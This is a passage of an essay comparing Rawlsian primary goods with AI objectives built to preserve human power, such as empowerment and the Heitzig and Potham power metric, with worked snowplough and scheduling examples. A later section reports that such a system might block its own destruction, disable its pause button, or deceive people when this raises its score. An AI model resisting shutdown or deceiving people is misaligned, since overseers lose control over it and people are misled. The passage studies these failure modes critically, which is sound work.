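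Pluralism gives another reason to rely on preferences, since people with different religions and politics want different things from the same system. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, reply that designers shouldn't accommodate every set of values, because some produce failing societies. They want every system to meet a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would allow different values beyond that. Most people could accept the first three whatever they think about well-being, but lawfulness is more doubtful as a universal minimum. Afghanistan bars girls over twelve from secondary school, so a strictly lawful assistant there might have to refuse to help a fourteen-year-old girl continue her education.

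Somebody also has to write the list, and the Christian benchmark shows how much that can matter. Leila writes her own instructions, so a defender of preferences can say that nobody else set that standard for her. This is much less true of a system trained on preferences, because the company that trains it decides whose preferences to collect, which answers to compare, and whether to ask people straight after a conversation or a month later. Those decisions shape what the system does for Leila as surely as a list would, and she is less likely to find out about them.

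Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose letting the people affected set the standard, which would meet part of this objection. This is more practical for a scheduling assistant than for a chatbot with a billion users. The porters at Leila's hospital could agree, for example, that the assistant should never book a shift within eleven hours of the last one unless the porter confirms it. They could do this without agreeing on what makes a life go well, and a porter who wanted the extra shift could still take it.

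## AI systems designed to preserve people's power to reach their goals

Leila's assistant could also try to keep many options open for her, setting aside both what she wants and what is good for her. Rawls treated money and liberty as all-purpose means because they help people with very different plans. Similarly, some AI researchers think a system that doesn't know a person's goal can still help by making many possible goals easier to reach.

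### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It shows how much difference someone's actions can make to what happens:

E = max [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

A is a sequence of actions and S is the situation that follows it. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. If every action has a predictable result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A woman in a corridor with eight doors to eight different rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If all the doors lead to the same room, she has none, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up.

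In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used empowerment to train assistants. In one simulation, four heavy blocks surrounded a person, and the assistant could move them. An assistant that tried to infer the person's destination always succeeded when it had only two candidates, one of them correct. When it treated every square as a candidate, it succeeded half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the destination. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person took about twice as many steps as when inference worked perfectly.

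Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Empowerment took too long to calculate, so they rewarded one copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft could reach. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one that lacked the extra reward. But when the reward was too large, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered because that kept the options open.

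*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) used a variant called "effective empowerment", meant to help people reach the states they want rather than every possible state. Assistants trained this way helped simulated partners in a cooking game.

### From outcomes to goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a measure of power that, unlike empowerment, refers to goals. They define a possible goal, g, as a set of situations, such as all those in which Leila is at the hospital at noon. The set of possible goals must be wide enough that whatever happens fulfils at least one of them. The system estimates V(g), Leila's chance of attaining g if that were her goal, without trying to find out which goal she has.

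To do this, it has to predict how someone pursuing g would act. Heitzig and Potham assume that people follow habits, make mistakes and know only so much:

P(a) = ν × P₀(a) + (1 − ν) × exp(β × Q(a)) / Z

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. ν is the share of her behaviour that comes from habit, and P₀(a) is the probability that habit leads her to a. Q(a) is her estimate of how well a would serve the goal, and β measures how reliably she picks actions with higher estimates. Z is the sum of the exponential terms for all her actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

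Her estimates may rest on false beliefs about what other people will do. The system also assumes that she expects the worst from it, except where it has made a binding commitment. If a machine has two unlabelled buttons, she can only guess which to press, even if one does what she wants. This gives the system a reason to label its buttons and keep its promises. V(g) uses the system's own prediction of what would happen, and delay reduces V(g). With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a guaranteed success ten steps later counts as about 0.90.

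A person's power, W, combines her chances for all the possible goals:

W = log₂ [ V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + … ]

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham generally use 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, since 4 × 0.5² is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

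The system then combines everyone's power at a given moment into a score, U:

U = −( 2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + … )^η

W₁ and W₂ are the first and second person's power, and ξ sets how much priority the less powerful get. U is always negative, and a score closer to zero is better. Setting η above 1 makes the system avoid times when people in general have little power, even if better times follow. To compare futures, it adds up the scores over time:

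T = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

U₀ is the score now, U₁ is the score one step later, and γ is slightly less than 1, so later scores count less. Since the future is uncertain, the system averages the total, T, over possible futures. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−T)^(−β_r), where β_r sets how strongly it favours better actions. If β_r is 5, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action with a total of −1 as one with a total of −2. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to always choose the action with the highest total, because their measure may have missed something important about power.

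A year later, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived similar formulas largely from axioms and added a parameter for aversion to uncertainty about the future. Under one axiom, moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases a person's power. This axiom and the others together imply that ζ is greater than 1.

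### A snowplough and two neighbours

Suppose an AI system runs a snowplough where Rosa and Sam live. Each has four possible goals for noon: to be at home, at work, at the shop or at the hospital. Both can certainly stay at home, and each has a 50 per cent chance of reaching any of the other places. The plough can clear Rosa's road, but only by pushing snow onto Sam's. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example sets ζ to 2 and both ξ and η to 1, and counts only what happens at noon.

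| Action | Rosa's chance of each trip | Sam's chance of each trip | Rosa's power | Sam's power | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the snow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −1.14 |
| Clear Rosa's road and bury Sam's | 1 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.04 | −1.22 |
| Clear Rosa's road and push a little snow onto Sam's | 1 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.57 | −0.93 |

If the plough leaves the snow, Sam's sum is 1² + 3 × 0.5², or 1.75, and log₂ 1.75 is 0.81. Burying his road would increase the two neighbours' total power from 1.61 bits to 2.04, but it scores worse because it would leave Sam almost no choice. Pushing a little snow onto his road scores best, although it makes him worse off.

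Suppose Sam is due at the hospital for kidney dialysis at noon. The third action cuts his chance of getting there from 50 to 40 per cent so that Rosa can go wherever she likes. The system would still favour this action, because it counts the hospital as one goal among four.

Heitzig and Potham suggest in the later paper that a system could weight each goal by the estimated probability that the person has it. If the system gave Sam's hospital goal a weight of 85 per cent and each of Sam's other goals 5 per cent, and still weighted Rosa's goals equally, it would favour leaving the snow. That is a better decision, but the system must now estimate what Sam wants.

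### What such a system would do

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small simulated grid. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of the grid, and the system counted every open square as a possible destination. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the formulas can produce helpful behavior in a very simple world. Neither paper tests the measure with real people, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for larger settings to later work.

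Their other results are calculations about simple imagined cases. For example, a system might ask someone to confirm an order in case she gave it by mistake. If she makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the system should ask once according to the 2026 paper, but twice according to the 2025 version. Leila's assistant might therefore explain exactly what "book the shifts" will do, ask whether she is sure, and then book them. That would be reasonable, and it wouldn't require a theory of what makes her life go well.

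Less reassuringly, the system would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. If it calculated that its help was valuable enough, or that people would pause it often, it might also disable the pause button. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since the system would do it only when that increases human power by their measure. But people may want to destroy a system because it has misjudged their power, and its own calculation can't show whether it has.

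The system could also have a reason to deceive people. In one example, two people do reasonably well if both cooperate, but each would do better by defecting while the other cooperates. If each falsely believes that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a 75 per cent chance of success. With true beliefs, one would succeed for certain and the other would have a one in three chance. The outcome with false beliefs scores higher, because cooperation gives the two people more power in total and shares it equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for misleading people about one another, which implies that the measure doesn't protect honesty by itself.

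### Beside Rawls's list

Neither Rawls nor Heitzig and Potham have to decide whether a life of prayer is better than a life of mountain climbing. The power measure reflects what people can do more closely than Rawls's list does. If Omar can't climb stairs, his chance of reaching an upstairs office is low whatever his income, so the measure accounts for differences in how well people can turn resources into results without a separate rule for disability.

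Measuring people's power to reach their goals also seems to avoid the index problem, but the ranking still depends on which goals somebody chooses. Nobody has to decide how many dollars a point of powers is worth, because money and authority both count only through the goals they help people attain. But the warehouse workers will come out ahead of the farmers if most of the chosen goals are things that money can buy, and behind them if many of the goals concern how a workplace is run.

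Under Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, a person's power depends only on their chances of reaching goals, whichever goals those are. Swapping Sam's chance of reaching the hospital with his chance of reaching the shop would leave his power unchanged. Treating all goals alike is itself a way of weighting them, and the proofs assume it. Rawls ranks the basic liberties above income and can explain this ranking by what citizens need. The power measure gives freedom of conscience no priority and counts it only as far as it affects which situations people can bring about.

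Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the set of possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. The system would then not have to study each individual, but the set would depend on the aims people commonly have, which Rawls refused to use as the basis for his list. A citizen's power score would also be harder to check than her share of Rawls's primary goods. She can look up the law and her income, but to check the score she would have to examine a machine's predictions about what would happen if she wanted thousands of different things.

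The measure has an advantage over satisfied preferences when an AI system influences what people want. Persuading Leila to want more overtime wouldn't raise her score, and neither would getting her used to having few choices. But her score also wouldn't fall if she gradually stopped thinking about any other life, because V(g) assumes that she already has the goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that AI can affect how people set and revise their goals, for better or worse. Rawls's second moral power includes the ability to set and revise goals, and he lists freedom of thought as a primary good partly to protect that ability.

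### Trivial options

A person's power score can rise without any change in her life. Suppose the snowplough's designers replace the goal "at the shop" with ten goals, one for each aisle. Sam's score before the plough moves then rises from 0.81 to 2 bits, although he is no more likely to be able to leave his road.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem in the 2026 paper. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the score would depend on how finely the system's model divides up the world, so a model that records aisles would still give Sam more power than one that doesn't. They had rejected a similar idea in 2025, partly because refining the model would cause problems with the goals, and that objection still seems right.

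Their treatment of human mistakes does limit the value of extra options. If a person chooses among k options that each achieve a different goal, her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β and ζ both equal to 2, that is about six. With twenty options, she would choose wrongly so often that her power would fall from 1.1 bits to 0.6. An assistant would therefore have a reason not to give Leila too many choices, but a choice among six brands of soap could still add as much to her power as a choice among six careers.

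### Power and well-being

Heitzig and Potham describe the ability to pursue diverse goals as essential for well-being. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that more of this ability always makes a life better, since a person can have many options and still be miserable. They compare the choice between people's power and other objectives for AI to the debate between the capability approach and traditional welfare economics, and call for a similar debate about AI.

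The difference matters most when someone wants to give up options permanently. In one example, the system can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. If she can otherwise attain about a hundred goals, it will provide the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would welcome that caution, but a system could have a similar reason to stop a monk from taking permanent vows, because he would probably keep them. The vows close off most careers and any family life, and the measure cannot show that he considers this a gain. Rawls's liberties protect his freedom to take the vows and to leave later.

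### Power over other people

Helping one person often gets in someone else's way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user while a bystander moved around the same small grid. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained ones reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on their training and abilities. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, one that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts, while one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27 per cent.

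Yang and colleagues then tried adding the two people's empowerment together. In the 106 layouts where an assistant designed to increase only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in about half and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did significantly worse. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about how much weight each person should get.

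Heitzig and Potham answer this with ξ. When ξ is 1, no gain in power for one other person who already has at least two options can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. This protection is weaker than a right, because the formula would count the loss as justified if two other people each went from two options to five. The 2026 paper proves that when everyone affected starts with two options, the protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others. For a city of a million people, ξ would have to be about 20. As ξ increases, the ranking comes to depend almost entirely on the least powerful person, much as Rawls's difference principle depends on the least advantaged group.

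Setting ξ leaves open what counts as power. A goal can be any set of situations, so one of Rosa's possible goals could be that Sam is stuck at home. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to be especially unlikely to give people the means to harm others, because the victim's loss would lower the score, but they say they haven't studied people's ability to affect one another's power. As the formula stands, the system would lower Sam's score to allow for the chance that Rosa will trap him, but it would count her ability to trap him as part of her power, just like her ability to get to the hospital. Under Rawls's first principle, Rosa's liberty has to be compatible with the same liberty for Sam, so it can't include the freedom to shut him in.
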